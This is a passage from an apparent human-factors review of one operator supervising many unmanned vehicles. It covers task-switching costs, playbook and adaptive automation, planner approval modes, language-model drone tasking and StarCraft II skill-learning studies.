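A supervisor with several plays under way often has to switch from one kind of task to another. A 2010 experiment measured the delay this causes in a game of capture the flag, with teams of four and eight semi-autonomous robots. People acted faster when they repeated the same kind of task than when they chose to switch to a different one. Switching took longer at a high level of automation than at a low one. The number of robots did not affect the delay from switching.

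One possible reason is that a highly automated command covers more, so the operator has more to recall or work out before giving the next one. Operators also chose for themselves whether to switch, so part of the delay may have been time spent deciding.

This complicates the capacity formulas, which treat automation mainly as a way to lengthen neglect time. Suppose that more automation raises neglect time from 120 to 180 seconds but also makes each switch slower:

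| | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 120 seconds | 20 seconds | 120/20 + 1 = 7 |
| More automation, no extra switching cost | 180 seconds | 20 seconds | 180/20 + 1 = 10 |
| More automation, 5 seconds extra per visit | 180 seconds | 25 seconds | 180/25 + 1 = about 8 |
| More automation, 10 seconds extra per visit | 180 seconds | 30 seconds | 180/30 + 1 = 7 |

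With these invented figures, ten extra seconds of switching per visit cancel the whole gain from an extra minute of neglect time. A designer who measured interaction time while people repeated one kind of task would miss the switching time and expect the operator to handle ten vehicles.

The order of the visits also matters, because interaction time depends partly on what the operator was doing just before. A single average for a vehicle and its interface doesn't capture this. An operator who deals with three similar problems in a row spends less time switching than one who alternates between different problems, but a vehicle with a different kind of problem then has to wait longer.

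The experiment simplifies one part of the designer's work. If a switch disrupts the operator equally with four robots and with eight, the designer can use one estimate of that disruption for both. Eight robots may still be harder to supervise than four, because a larger team may give the operator more reasons to switch.

### Managing aircraft as teams

Plays let an operator command several vehicles at once. The operator can also group vehicles into standing teams, which leaves fewer possible conflicts to track. Three aircraft form three pairs in which one might get in the other's way, and nine form 36. If the operator groups nine aircraft into three teams and the software keeps the aircraft in each team out of each other's way, only three pairs of teams remain to track.

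Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, studied five aerospace students who used simulated aircraft to look for wildfires. The session had three ten-minute phases, and the students started with three aircraft and had more than six in the later phases. They could assign aircraft to a team for each search area, and software then helped divide the area, allocate the aircraft and plan their paths.

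Most students managed the first three aircraft individually, then switched to managing teams as the number of aircraft grew. Those who did not switch said the automation was not transparent or reliable enough to trust. Planke and colleagues observed that the students tended to keep better situation awareness when they managed teams.

Even so, the session became much harder. The average workload rating rose from 2.9 in the first phase to 7.8 in the last, while the rating for situation awareness fell from 9.6 to 4.0. The experiment had no group that worked without teams, so it cannot show how much worse the ratings would have been without them. The students who chose to use teams may also have already been better at the task.

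Even with the aircraft grouped into teams, the students had to attend to individual ones. They dealt with faults, reassigned aircraft and steered a camera by hand to locate a fire. Sometimes they failed to step in when an aircraft needed them, because they were busy, had overlooked the problem among the other information, or assumed the automation would solve it.

This remaining work limits how many more vehicles one person can supervise by grouping them into teams. In a hypothetical case, each team of three aircraft needs 20 seconds of attention and can then run unattended for 120. By the basic formula, one operator can handle seven teams, or 21 aircraft. But if every aircraft also needs ten seconds of its own in each 140-second round, a team takes up 50 seconds and the operator can handle only about eight aircraft. Operators have also used plays to direct a swarm of 100 vehicles, and at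 that size individual attention has to be rare.

### Who decides how much to automate

Playbook is an example of adaptable automation, in which the operator decides when to hand over a task and how much of it. In adaptive automation, the system makes that decision, and it might take over a task when a particular event occurs, when the operator's performance drops, or when physiological signs suggest overload.

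*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a trade-off between letting the operator control the automation and letting the system decide for itself. An operator who controls the automation knows what it is doing but has one more thing to manage. A system that decides for itself spares the operator that work but may behave unpredictably. Some people also dislike having a computer decide when they may do their own job.

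In one experiment, people supervised one aircraft and one ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for icons that changed. In one condition, people identified the aircraft's targets themselves throughout. In another, software took over this task at a set point. In the adaptive condition, software took over only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

Fixed and adaptive automation both lowered workload and helped people notice changes. Adaptive automation helped more, which suggests that matching the help to the person is useful. But participants could not choose when to hand over the task, so the experiment does not show whether adaptive automation is better than adaptable automation such as Playbook.

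Turning automation on and off can itself hurt performance. In *Adaptive Automation As A Task Switching And Task Congruence Challenge* (2011), the switches that adaptive automation caused made performance worse when demand was high and better when it was low. A system meant to help overloaded people would therefore tend to switch automation on when switching does the most harm. In the same experiment, more automation helped at any level of demand. Together, the two results favour switching automation on before a busy period and leaving it on until the period ends.

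A system that waits for performance to fall may be too slow. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo note that measures of performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change. They suggest that operators could set the conditions for automation before a mission, when they have time to think. During the mission, the system could take over tasks under management by consent or management by exception, and could start some emergency responses without asking.

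These compromises keep the operator in charge without requiring a new decision about every task. But there is still a case for letting the system adapt. In 2026, US Army aviation researchers warned that pilots may misuse automation they start themselves, rely on it too much or fail to use it.

### Seeing what a play is doing

An operator who calls a play does not choose each vehicle's actions, and so may not know what the vehicles will do next. If an aircraft turns away from the target, it may be heading for the staging point, running low on fuel or malfunctioning, and all three could look the same on a map.

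Typed lists have the advantage that the operator can read what each vehicle will do next. The helicopter display in the 1980s showed the first four lines of each vehicle's list. Playbook can show similar information, since it already has to turn each play into specific tasks. Miller and colleagues recommended displaying the vehicles' progress against the intended play, because an operator who sees only positions and instrument readings has to work out whether the plan is going well.

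The wildfire study gives some support for this, because the students who refused to use teams complained that they could not see enough of what the automation was doing. But their complaint was about trust, and a display that increases trust does not necessarily help people notice mistakes. The RoboFlag comparison of eight interfaces cannot settle the question, because it varied the commands people could give, not how much they could see of what the robots were going to do.

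A 2007 experiment by Rovira and colleagues, described by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, provides more direct evidence on mistakes. People had to choose an enemy target and a friendly unit to attack it. Some received a list of possible pairings with facts such as the distances involved. Others received advice as a ranked list, the top three choices or a single best choice. The software was right 80 percent of the time in some sessions and 60 percent in others.

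When the software was right, advice improved people's decisions more than facts did. When the software was wrong, people's accuracy dropped sharply with all three kinds of advice but not with the list of facts. The drop was larger with the more reliable software, presumably because people had less reason to check it.

The task did not involve supervising vehicles, so it provides only indirect evidence about plays. It suggests that a display should show both a plan and the facts behind it. For the aircraft that turns away, this might mean showing its next destination alongside its fuel and the distance home. The operator could then judge whether the turn makes sense instead of having to trust the software.

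But an operator who checks every action the software fills in loses much of the time the play saved. A display would take less time to check if it showed the overall progress of each play and let the operator open the details of one vehicle when something looked wrong. Freedy and colleagues designed their system status display this way. It still depends on the operator noticing problems, which the students in the wildfire study sometimes failed to do.

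## Planning software that writes the queue

An operator who calls a play decides what should happen next and leaves the details to the software. Planning software can make that decision too, by working out which vehicle should do which tasks and in what order. The operator then judges the resulting schedule. This saves a lot of choosing and typing, but the operator has to recognise a bad schedule without having written it.

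### One planning cycle

*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes a system called OPS-USERS. One operator uses it to supervise several vehicles of different kinds as they search for moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

Some tasks come from the operator, who marks areas on a map for the vehicles to search. When a vehicle detects a target, the operator identifies it as hostile, friendly or unknown and gives it a priority. The software then creates further tasks to track the target and, if it is hostile, to attack it. The software also adds trips to refuel.

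The vehicles divide the tasks in a kind of auction. Each vehicle picks the tasks that would most raise its own plan's score and bids the amount each would add. Each task goes to the highest bidder, and the vehicles repeat the process until no two of them claim the same task. If a new search task would raise vehicle A's score from 10 to 16 and vehicle B's from 4 to 12, A bids 6 and B bids 8, so B gets the task even though A's total would have been higher. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the planner takes less than a second.

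The operator then inspects the proposed schedule and accepts, rejects or changes it, for example by choosing which tasks to include. The vehicles plan their own paths and can swap tasks among themselves if conditions change. They cannot launch a weapon until the operator approves. New targets and new search areas start the cycle again.

The operator can improve on the planner because the planner plans only a short way ahead. The number of possible search paths grows exponentially with their length, so in the experiment the software planned only four waypoints ahead. It could therefore keep a vehicle busy nearby while a distant area went unsearched, and the operator could correct this by marking that area. Human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50 percent, but made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

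### Approving a plan or stopping it

A planner can wait for the operator's approval (management by consent) or go ahead unless the operator objects (management by exception). In 2002, Ruff and colleagues compared both methods with manual control. Each participant controlled one, two or four simulated aircraft, with a decision aid that was either perfect or right 95 percent of the time.

According to the review by Chen and colleagues, people in that study destroyed the most targets per missile under management by consent, and their aircraft survived best. Situation awareness was also highest with consent, lower with manual control and lowest with management by exception. It fell under all three methods as the number of aircraft rose, most of all under manual control.

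Management by consent took more effort when the aid was imperfect because people double-checked its proposals. People also trusted the imperfect aid less as they took on more aircraft, whereas trust in the perfect aid grew under management by consent. One possible reason is that an operator with four aircraft receives more proposals, and so sees more mistakes, than an operator with one.

Consent no longer had an advantage in the team's 2004 study, in which the software proposed new routes and identified targets for two or four aircraft. But participants rarely used the software's help under any of the conditions, even when they were short of time, so the study provides little evidence about which form of approval works better for people who do use it.

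In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell object that both studies applied the same level of automation to flying, navigating and managing the mission. A designer can't tell from the results which of these jobs benefited from automation.

In a 1998 survey of airline pilots by Olson and Sarter, most preferred management by consent in normal conditions, but management by exception when they were busy or short of time, or when the task was very complex or not critical. In a later simulation, pilots under time pressure often consented without noticing a conflict in the plan, especially when the automation did more than they expected. An operator's approval is therefore weak evidence that the operator has checked the plan.

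Checking can also use up the time that automation saves. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report an experiment in which people took longer to plan routes when the level of automation was high, because they spent extra time verifying an imperfect aid's suggestions.

### Timelines and warnings

A display that makes a schedule easier to judge should reduce the effort of checking it. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested this with four versions of a schedule display. Cummings and Mitchell drew their wait-time figures from this four-aircraft experiment.

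| Version | What it gave the operator | Score in the busier session |
|---|---|---|
| Text table | Arrival times, deadlines and the next action due | In between |
| Timeline | The same schedule as coloured bars covering the next 15 minutes | In between |
| Timeline with warnings | Highlighted busy periods and suggested later deadlines | Lowest |
| Timeline with automatic firing | Armed and fired the weapons unless the operator stopped it | Highest |

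Only the difference between the highest and lowest scores was statistically significant, and in the quieter session the four versions did not differ reliably.

The timeline let people compare positions instead of clock times. If the mark for an aircraft's arrival was to the right of the coloured block for its firing window, the aircraft would be late. The third version counted a period as busy if several aircraft would have to arm, fire or assess damage at once. To lighten a busy period, the operator could ask commanders for a later deadline.

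The chance that commanders would grant a request depended on how early the operator made it:

chance of approval = 1 − e^(−*t*/450)

where *t* is the number of seconds before the deadline. The chance was about 86 percent at fifteen minutes, 49 percent at five minutes and 12 percent at one minute. The participants did not know the formula, only that early requests had a better chance. Each reply took five seconds, during which they could not make another request.

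These requests help explain why people with the warnings became so absorbed in the schedule. They made the most requests, often until the last moment, and each suggestion dealt with only one clash and could cause another later. People with the text table never requested delays to spread out their work, only to rescue a deadline they were about to miss, and this simpler strategy served them better.

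The timeline also drew attention away from the map. Many people who used it, with or without the warnings, rarely looked at the map and let aircraft fly straight through areas where enemies could fire on them. Those with the text table had to keep comparing its times with a clock on the map screen. Checking both was hard work, and they reported a high workload even in the quieter session, but it helped them notice problems on the map.

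Later work by Cummings and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues describe, had better results with timelines and other displays of scheduling conflicts. But showing people a conflict without a useful solution was no better than not showing it. They also advised designers to make a warning only as prominent as the problem is important, since a striking display of a minor conflict can hide a more serious one.

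Automatic firing gave the highest scores and the shortest waits, but it did not stop people from destroying targets that commanders had removed from the list. Mitchell and colleagues blamed complacency, because people with automatic firing made more of these errors than people with either of the other timelines. However, only seven such errors occurred in the busier session across all four versions, and people who fired by hand from the text table made the most. The experiment therefore does not show that automatic firing caused the errors.

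The same group also made little use of the veto. They correctly stopped an aircraft from arming or firing thirteen times, but used the veto button for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, although this took more steps. They seemed to regard managing routes as their own job and firing as the computer's.

Some people became overloaded in the busier session, whichever display they had. One man left an aircraft circling for more than seven minutes but kept two others close to their plans. Another tried to keep all four aircraft going, missed targets with several of them, and recovered only after he gave up on one. A planner could help when this happens by proposing which aircraft to neglect, but none of the four versions did this.

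### How often to propose a new plan

A planner that needs less than a second can produce new schedules much faster than anyone can judge them. If an operator takes ten seconds to judge each one, a proposal every 30 seconds takes a third of the operator's time, while one every two minutes takes about 8 percent.

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart tested three rates of replanning with a mixed team of simulated vehicles. Rapid replanning could raise the operator's workload so much that the whole system performed worse.

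Performance also depended on whether operators followed the software's prompts to consider a new plan. Some ignored the prompts and rapidly requested new plans at times they chose themselves. This increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Operators with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and performed better. Those with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft tended to perform poorly.

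The researchers did not assign people to follow or ignore the prompts, so these findings do not establish that trusting the planner improves performance. An operator who has already fallen behind may ignore a prompt for lack of time, so poor performance could cause disagreement with the planner as well as result from it. An experiment that trained one group to answer every prompt could help separate the two explanations.

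Designers could also let operators choose the rate of replan alerts. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports an experiment that started people at one of three rates and let them change it. Most did, and they favoured particular intervals regardless of their starting rate. This suggests that operators have a pace they find comfortable, though the vehicles may not achieve the most at that pace.

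### Changing the planner's goals

Operators may reject a plan because they want something different from what the software is trying to achieve. A planner compares schedules by means of an objective function, a formula that gives each schedule a score. In a simple case with two goals,

score = (weight for tracking × tracking) + (weight for searching × searching)

Suppose plan A rates 9 for tracking known targets and 3 for searching, while plan B rates 5 and 8. If the software counts only tracking, it chooses A, 9 to 5. If it gives both goals a weight of 1, it chooses B, 13 to 12. An operator who wants more searching would be right to reject A, even though the software calculated correctly.

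In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change the goals during a mission. In one version operators could choose only one goal at a time, and in another they could choose any combination, with equal weights. When they could combine goals, operators had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity, and they rated their own performance and confidence highest. They also changed the goals less often, perhaps because operators limited to one goal had to keep switching. Mission performance did not differ significantly.

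Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several aircraft in advance. The instructions encouraged them to destroy valuable targets and keep the mission short. In some sessions they could also adjust the weights for five factors, including risk and distance. The best plans, judged only by target value and mission time, came from an interface that did not let people adjust the weights.

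But the participants said afterwards that they had also considered factors such as how much risk they would tolerate. Their plans may therefore have been worse by the official measure but better by their own standards. This makes it difficult to test whether human judgement improves a plan, because researchers who score plans only on the goals they gave the software will miss any improvement that comes from a goal they left out.

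### Advice on which vehicle to help

Software can also advise operators on how to divide their time. Crandall and Cummings found that people who sent robots into a maze to fetch objects did best with four to six robots. A later study with sixteen people gave a similar result. Participants given eight robots could have done as well as with six by leaving two outside the maze, but only three of the sixteen did something like this.

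Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, used a simulation of the operator and robots to calculate which robots the operator should help first in each minute of the mission. They then tested this advice on twelve people with eight robots each. In one version, people chose the next robot themselves. In another, the software highlighted the robots it recommended. In the third, the software chose the next robot when people pressed a button marked "Next".

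The simulation had predicted that its order would improve results, but the scores did not differ significantly among the three versions. One trivial reason was that the researchers had upgraded the computer since the first study, and the new mouse wheel was more sensitive. People now took 15 seconds instead of 20 for the map search before each pickup, which made the original predictions wrong.

After the researchers corrected for the mouse, the simulation still had a more basic error. It assumed that people would spend the same time on each robot whether they or the software chose it. They actually took about 1.6 seconds longer when the software chose, partly because they had to work out what the robot was doing. An operator who has just decided to help a robot already knows why it needs help. With the longer times included, the simulation's predictions matched the results well.

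Computed advice should guide operators, not dictate to them, because it relies on measurements of how people worked before they had the advice. The advice itself changes how they work, and small changes in equipment or circumstances can also make the measurements out of date. If the software only highlights a vehicle, an operator who sees that the advice is wrong can ignore it, but if it chooses the next vehicle, a mistake sends the operator's attention to the wrong one.

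The experiment gives stronger evidence against automatic choice than for highlighting recommendations. People's choices matched the recommendations about 50 percent of the time without advice and about 60 percent with highlighting, which is a small change, and highlighting did not significantly improve their scores. Eight of the twelve participants preferred highlighting, and some said that it drew their attention to robots they might have missed. Eight liked automatic choice least, although it produced the lowest workload.

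Another option is to put an agent between the operator and the robots. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 study of robotic exploration by Stubbs and colleagues, in which a "robot proxy" helped the operator plan and supervised the less autonomous robots. People with the proxy made more accurate plans, had to replan less often and finished faster. They also understood the robots' abilities better, even though working through a proxy could easily have obscured those abilities. The designers built the proxy to improve shared understanding between people and robots, so better communication may have helped as much as delegation.

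### Relying on software too much or too little

In principle, an operator should override the software when

chance that the operator is right > chance that the software is right

This is difficult to apply because people are poor judges of their own accuracy. Mistakes in checking also matter more as the software improves. Imagine an operator who catches half of the bad plans and replaces them with good ones, but also replaces one good plan in ten with a bad one:

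| Good plans from the software, out of 100 | Good plans after the operator's checks |
|---|---|
| 60 | 60 − 6 + 20 = 74 |
| 90 | 90 − 9 + 5 = 86 |

The checks help with the weaker planner but do harm with the better one. They may still be worthwhile with the better planner if the five bad plans the operator catches would have killed someone and the nine good plans the operator spoils only cause delays.

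People sometimes rely on automation too little and sometimes too much. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues review, 84 percent of participants who knew that a target-detection aid was better than they were still tended to underuse it. But in a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from a fault-finding aid. Earlier research found that people relied too much on automation when they had several tasks but not when they had only one. This is a particular problem for supervisors of several vehicles, who almost always have several tasks.

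Manzey's experiment also provides evidence of lost skill, because people who had worked with the highest level of automation performed worse when they went back to doing the task by hand. Manzey and colleagues recommended medium levels of automation where people need to keep their manual skills. The experiment used a simulated fault-finding task, so it does not show how quickly a working operator would forget how to write a schedule.

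A designer who follows that advice has to decide which tasks to automate, and mixing levels of automation causes problems. In an experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people assigned new tasks to aircraft and then planned the routes. They were faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one had much more than the other. People also performed better with similar levels in a later, busier version of the experiment. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference to mode errors, in which people act on a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing.

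How much people rely on software also depends on when they see its answer. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who decided before seeing the software's answer tended to stick to their own, even when it was worse. Those who saw the answer together with the picture they were judging tended to rely on it too much. Asking operators to decide first therefore protects their independent judgement but can make them stubborn. Writing a whole schedule first would also take them too long, so a designer could ask only which vehicle should take the most urgent task, and then show the plan.

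Training is a more direct remedy. Beck and colleagues found that performance feedback combined with practice scenarios made people less likely to misjudge whether the aid was better, and less likely to refuse an aid they knew was better. Neither remedy helps much if the planner is poor. In a review, Wickens and Dixon found that automation that was right less than about 70 percent of the time was worse than none.

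### Goals in ordinary language

Operators may also struggle to tell a planner what they want. In a US Navy programme, some found it hard to state their goals and constraints in the form the planning software required. Language models can avoid this problem by turning a spoken or written request into a list of tasks.

In the simplest method, the model receives a description of the drone's commands along with the request. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives the example "survey the perimeter at 20 m", which a model can convert into waypoints without special training. Writing an unrestricted program is slow, so TypeFly limits the model to a small language with commands such as take off, move and rotate. This cuts the time to under half a second, about a tenth of what unrestricted methods need. The result is much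 like the typed command lists of the 1980s, but the model writes the list instead of the operator.

Other systems limit the model in different ways. The system in *Chat with UAV* (2025) sorts each request into a fixed category, builds a plan from a library of behaviours, and translates the plan into drone instructions. It splits long tasks into parts short enough for the drone to run. *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026) describes a smaller model that was trained on pairs of requests and programs, many of which ChatGPT had generated, and then used to control simulated drones.

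Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, applied the idea to larger aircraft. Their language model only interprets the instruction, and other components choose the route, the waypoints and the exact trajectory. Across more than 2,000 pairs of US airports, the system succeeded in over 97 percent of missions and took less than three seconds to turn an instruction into a flight plan.

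These results are impressive for translation, but supervision also depends on what happens when the software fails. An operator who sends out 100 missions at a 97 percent success rate should expect about three failures. The older research on automation suggests that people check less carefully when software is nearly always right. A success rate measured on the software alone does not show whether an operator supervising several aircraft would catch those failures in time.

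Developers are also using language models to manage groups of drones. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025), a study of how researchers and developers combine the two technologies, lists uses such as assigning tasks to several drones and reassigning those tasks as conditions change. Another use is condensing the drones' status, logs and routes into short reports. These could save an operator a lot of reading, but an operator who sees only the report will miss any problem it leaves out.

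Some designers want missions to run without an operator. *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning* (2025) argues that people respond slowly, can handle only so much at once and may lose their connection to the drone. Its system, SRDrone, evaluates how well a mission went from the drone's movements and then revises the plan, without real-time human supervision. This could correct a plan that fails to reach its goal, but it is less likely to help if the drone has perfectly carried out a misunderstood request.

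In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) give language models a much smaller role. In their company's system, a language model translates what people want and helps them review evidence, but does not make consequential decisions. Separate software checks each consequential action against fixed limits and can refuse it. People approve these actions and can override the system. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a model that checks its own work, or the work of a similar model, often has the same blind spots.

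Separate checks are useful for limits that someone can write down in advance. A rule can stop a drone from entering a no-fly zone, but it can't detect that the operator meant the perimeter of a different building. To catch that mistake, the operator has to look at the planned route before the drone sets off.

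## How people become fast at commanding many units

The helicopter experiments of the 1980s recorded how a few practised people commanded their vehicles, but not how they had learned to do it. In the 2010s, psychologists began using real-time strategy games, which record every command, to study that learning. In StarCraft II, the game used in most of the work described here, a player builds an economy, trains units and sends them to destroy an opponent's base. Both players act at the same time, and a player can give a unit several orders to carry out in sequence.

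The game resembles supervising vehicles in some ways. Units carry out their orders while the player attends to something else, and the main screen shows only a small part of the map, so the player has to keep moving the view.

### A cycle of looking and acting

Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool in the Study of Complex Skill Learning*, analysed one game from each of 3,360 players at seven levels of skill. Six levels were leagues of the online game: Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond and Masters. The seventh was a group of 55 professionals, whose recordings came from a major tournament. Players made an average of 1,635 moves each per game, compared with about 40 in chess.

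The researchers first divided each game into looks, which were periods of about a quarter of a second or more when the player's view stayed in roughly the same place. A look during which the player gave at least one command was a "perception-action cycle", and these cycles filled about 87 percent of playing time.

For example, a player moves the view to a bridge, sees enemy soldiers there, orders three tanks to attack and moves the view back to base. The time between the view reaching the bridge and the player giving the first order is the action latency, which averaged 0.72 seconds across all players.

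Bronze players typically took five seconds per cycle and gave slightly more than four commands in each. Professionals took about half as long but gave nearly the same number of commands per cycle. A Bronze player could therefore deal with about 12 places a minute, and a professional with about 24.

For a supervisor of vehicles, this would amount to halving interaction time. If vehicles can run alone for 120 seconds and interaction time falls from 20 seconds to 10, the basic fan-out formula gives 13 vehicles instead of seven. The shorter action latency is equally consistent with Kirlik's view that experts come to see what to do and with faster reasoning, because the player both perceives and decides in that time.

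### What separates one level from the next

Thompson and colleagues then tested which of 15 measures could distinguish players of different levels. They compared leagues two steps apart, because neighbouring leagues overlapped too much. For each pair of leagues, a statistical program predicted a player's league from the measures. They ranked the measures by how much each contributed to correct predictions, and discarded any that did no better than a column of random numbers.

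| Levels compared | Correct if the program always guessed the larger group | Correct using the measures | Rank of action latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze and Gold | 78% | 82% | 2nd |
| Silver and Platinum | 70% | 78% | 1st |
| Gold and Diamond | 59% | 79% | 1st |
| Platinum and Masters | 57% | 81% | 1st |
| Diamond and professional | 94% | 97% | 4th |

Twelve measures helped distinguish skill levels in at least one comparison, but only six helped in all five. The rate at which players produced workers, who gather resources, distinguished the lower levels from each other but did not distinguish Diamond players from professionals. Producing workers is a routine task that players must keep returning to while they fight. Thompson and colleagues think that better players have learned to do it almost automatically, which frees their attention. They note that an experiment could test this by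 giving players an extra mental task and seeing whether worker production suffers.

Shortcut keys became more important for telling skill levels apart as skill rose. A player can assign a group of units or buildings to a number key, called a hotkey, and later press that key to select the whole group. Selecting groups with hotkeys ranked sixth for telling Bronze players from Gold players and third for telling Diamond players from professionals. Assigning groups to hotkeys rose from seventh to second, behind only the overall rate of actions.

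That last comparison is the least reliable because it included only 55 professional games, and those came from a tournament while the others were ordinary online matches. Professionals may also use shortcut keys so much because they deliberately train to do so. A later collection, *SC2EGSet*, contains 17,895 recordings of tournament games from 2016 to 2022, enough to study top players much more closely.

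Comparing only beginners with experts would have been misleading. When the researchers compared Bronze players with professionals, selecting by hotkey looked more important than action latency, although latency had ranked higher in all four comparisons below professional level. The 1980s comparison between a novice and an expert has the same weakness, because it can show how the two differ but not which difference an intermediate operator should work on next.

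### Command chunks

One explanation for fast commanding is chunking, in which practice joins several actions into a unit that a person can start with one decision. Suppose a player has assigned three barracks to the 4 key, and the A key trains a soldier. A beginner who wants a soldier has to remember the number, press 4, remember the letter and press A. After enough practice, the player decides to train a soldier and presses 4 and A without having to recall each key separately.

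Unlike a command queue, a chunk is stored in the person, and it lets the operator enter commands with less thought.

If people plan a whole chunk of actions before starting it, the first action should be slow and the rest quick. Thompson, McColeman and colleagues (2017), in *Using video game telemetry data to research motor chunking*, found this pattern in 996,163 action sequences from 3,317 players. But the slow first action is weak evidence of chunking here, because the researchers grouped the actions between two screen movements, and a player who has just moved the screen needs a moment to see what is there.

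In *Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed* (2019), Thompson, McColeman and colleagues tested whether chunks explain why skilled players are faster. They counted a sequence of two to four actions as a chunk if a player used it more often than chance would predict. For example, if 20 percent of a player's actions are hotkey selections and 10 percent are training orders, chance alone would produce a selection followed by a training order in 2 percent of pairs, or 10 times in 500 pairs. If the player did it 40 times, the sequence would count as a chunk.

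Players at the lowest level took an average of 1,019 milliseconds per action, and those at the highest took 234. To show what chunking would have to achieve to explain this, the researchers imagined that an action takes 100 milliseconds inside a chunk and 1,100 outside one, and that chunks grow from 10 percent of a player's actions to 80 percent:

lowest level: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,100 = 1,000 milliseconds

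highest level: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,100 = 300 milliseconds

Among the real players, however, better players had only a few more chunks, and chunks made up about 20 percent of actions at every level. Chunks also saved no time overall. The later actions in a chunk took 563 milliseconds, but the first took 720, which cancelled out the gain. Skilled players were instead faster at everything, including repeated right-clicks that mostly replaced the previous order. Their action sequences were also more varied than those of weaker players.

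The test may have missed some of the benefit because it sorted actions into only seven types. Pressing 4 and A counted as the same sequence as selecting any other group and training any other unit, even though a player might have practised one of them thousands of times and the other hardly at all. But this limitation would not explain why players also became faster at pointless clicks.

The researchers suggest that chunks could still help by leaving more attention for planning, but they did not measure workload. The result is a reason not to rely on drilling a few standard command sequences when training operators. An operator who can enter ER6:G,G,A without thinking may still be slow to notice that red enemy 6 has moved.

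### The power law of practice

Practice usually brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. Psychologists often describe this with the power law of practice:

*T* = *T*₁ × *N*^(−*b*)

*T*₁ is the time a task takes on the first attempt, *T* is the time it takes on attempt number *N*, and *b* sets how fast the person learns. Suppose that a new operator needs 10 seconds to enter a command and that *b* is 0.32:

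| Attempt | Time to enter the command |
|---|---|
| 1st | 10 seconds |
| 10th | 4.8 seconds |
| 100th | 2.3 seconds |
| 1,000th | 1.1 seconds |

Each tenfold increase in practice cuts the time per repetition by about half. The first 99 repetitions shorten it by nearly eight seconds, and the next 900 by just over one second.

In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom explained the curve by chunking. They proposed that people learn short patterns early because they come up often, and take longer to learn long patterns because they are rarer. The StarCraft results are evidence against this explanation for that game, but the curve could still be accurate for another reason.

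At the same invented learning rate, a StarCraft player would need roughly 100 times as much practice to get from 1,019 milliseconds per action to 234 through practice alone. Bronze players reported an average of 264 hours, so professionals would need about 26,000. At their usual six to nine hours a day, six days a week, that would take about eleven years. Many professionals had played strategy games for a decade or more, though probably not always at that pace. Part of the gap may come from selection, since naturally quick people are more likely to become professionals.

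A smooth average can also hide how individuals learn. If ten people each improve suddenly, but at different points in their training, their average completion time falls gradually even though no individual's does. *Master Maker*, a 2017 study of how players master games, reports that players develop ingrained personal habits, which they fall back on under pressure, and that intense practice can produce bursts of improvement. A trainee who has stopped improving for a week has therefore not necessarily reached a limit.

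The league studies cannot show such bursts because they include only one game per person. *Association between real-time strategy video game learning outcomes* followed 22 people through about 90 matches each, enough to plot a separate curve for each player. *Creative experiences and brain clocks* (2025) describes a programme in which 24 people who played few video games received 30 hours of StarCraft II training over three to four weeks. Programmes like this can capture the steep early part of the curve, which Bronze players had already passed.

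### Gamers and pilots as supervisors

Skill at a game is useful to an employer only if it transfers to supervising real vehicles. Some researchers assume that it does. *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data*, a study of drone supervision, recruited 22 young men with gaming experience to stand in for future operators because no expert operators of the experimental system existed.

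*Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Operators' Accuracy and Confidence of Decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017) compared four groups of 15 people: video-game players, private pilots, professional pilots, and people with no flying or gaming experience. Participants watched a 33-minute simulated cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. The flight paused 21 times for a decision, such as whether to let the software fly the aircraft or fly it by hand. Each time, participants had 45 seconds to choose one of three options and rate their confidence.

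The last column below shows how closely people's confidence tracked whether they were right in the most dangerous situations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Group | Correct decisions out of 21 | Average confidence out of 10 | Match between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flying nor gaming | 13.5 | 7.0 | −0.10 |
| Video-game players | 14.8 | 8.2 | 0.27 |
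| Private pilots | 15.2 | 7.6 | 0.09 |
| Professional pilots | 15.7 | 8.6 | 0.04 |

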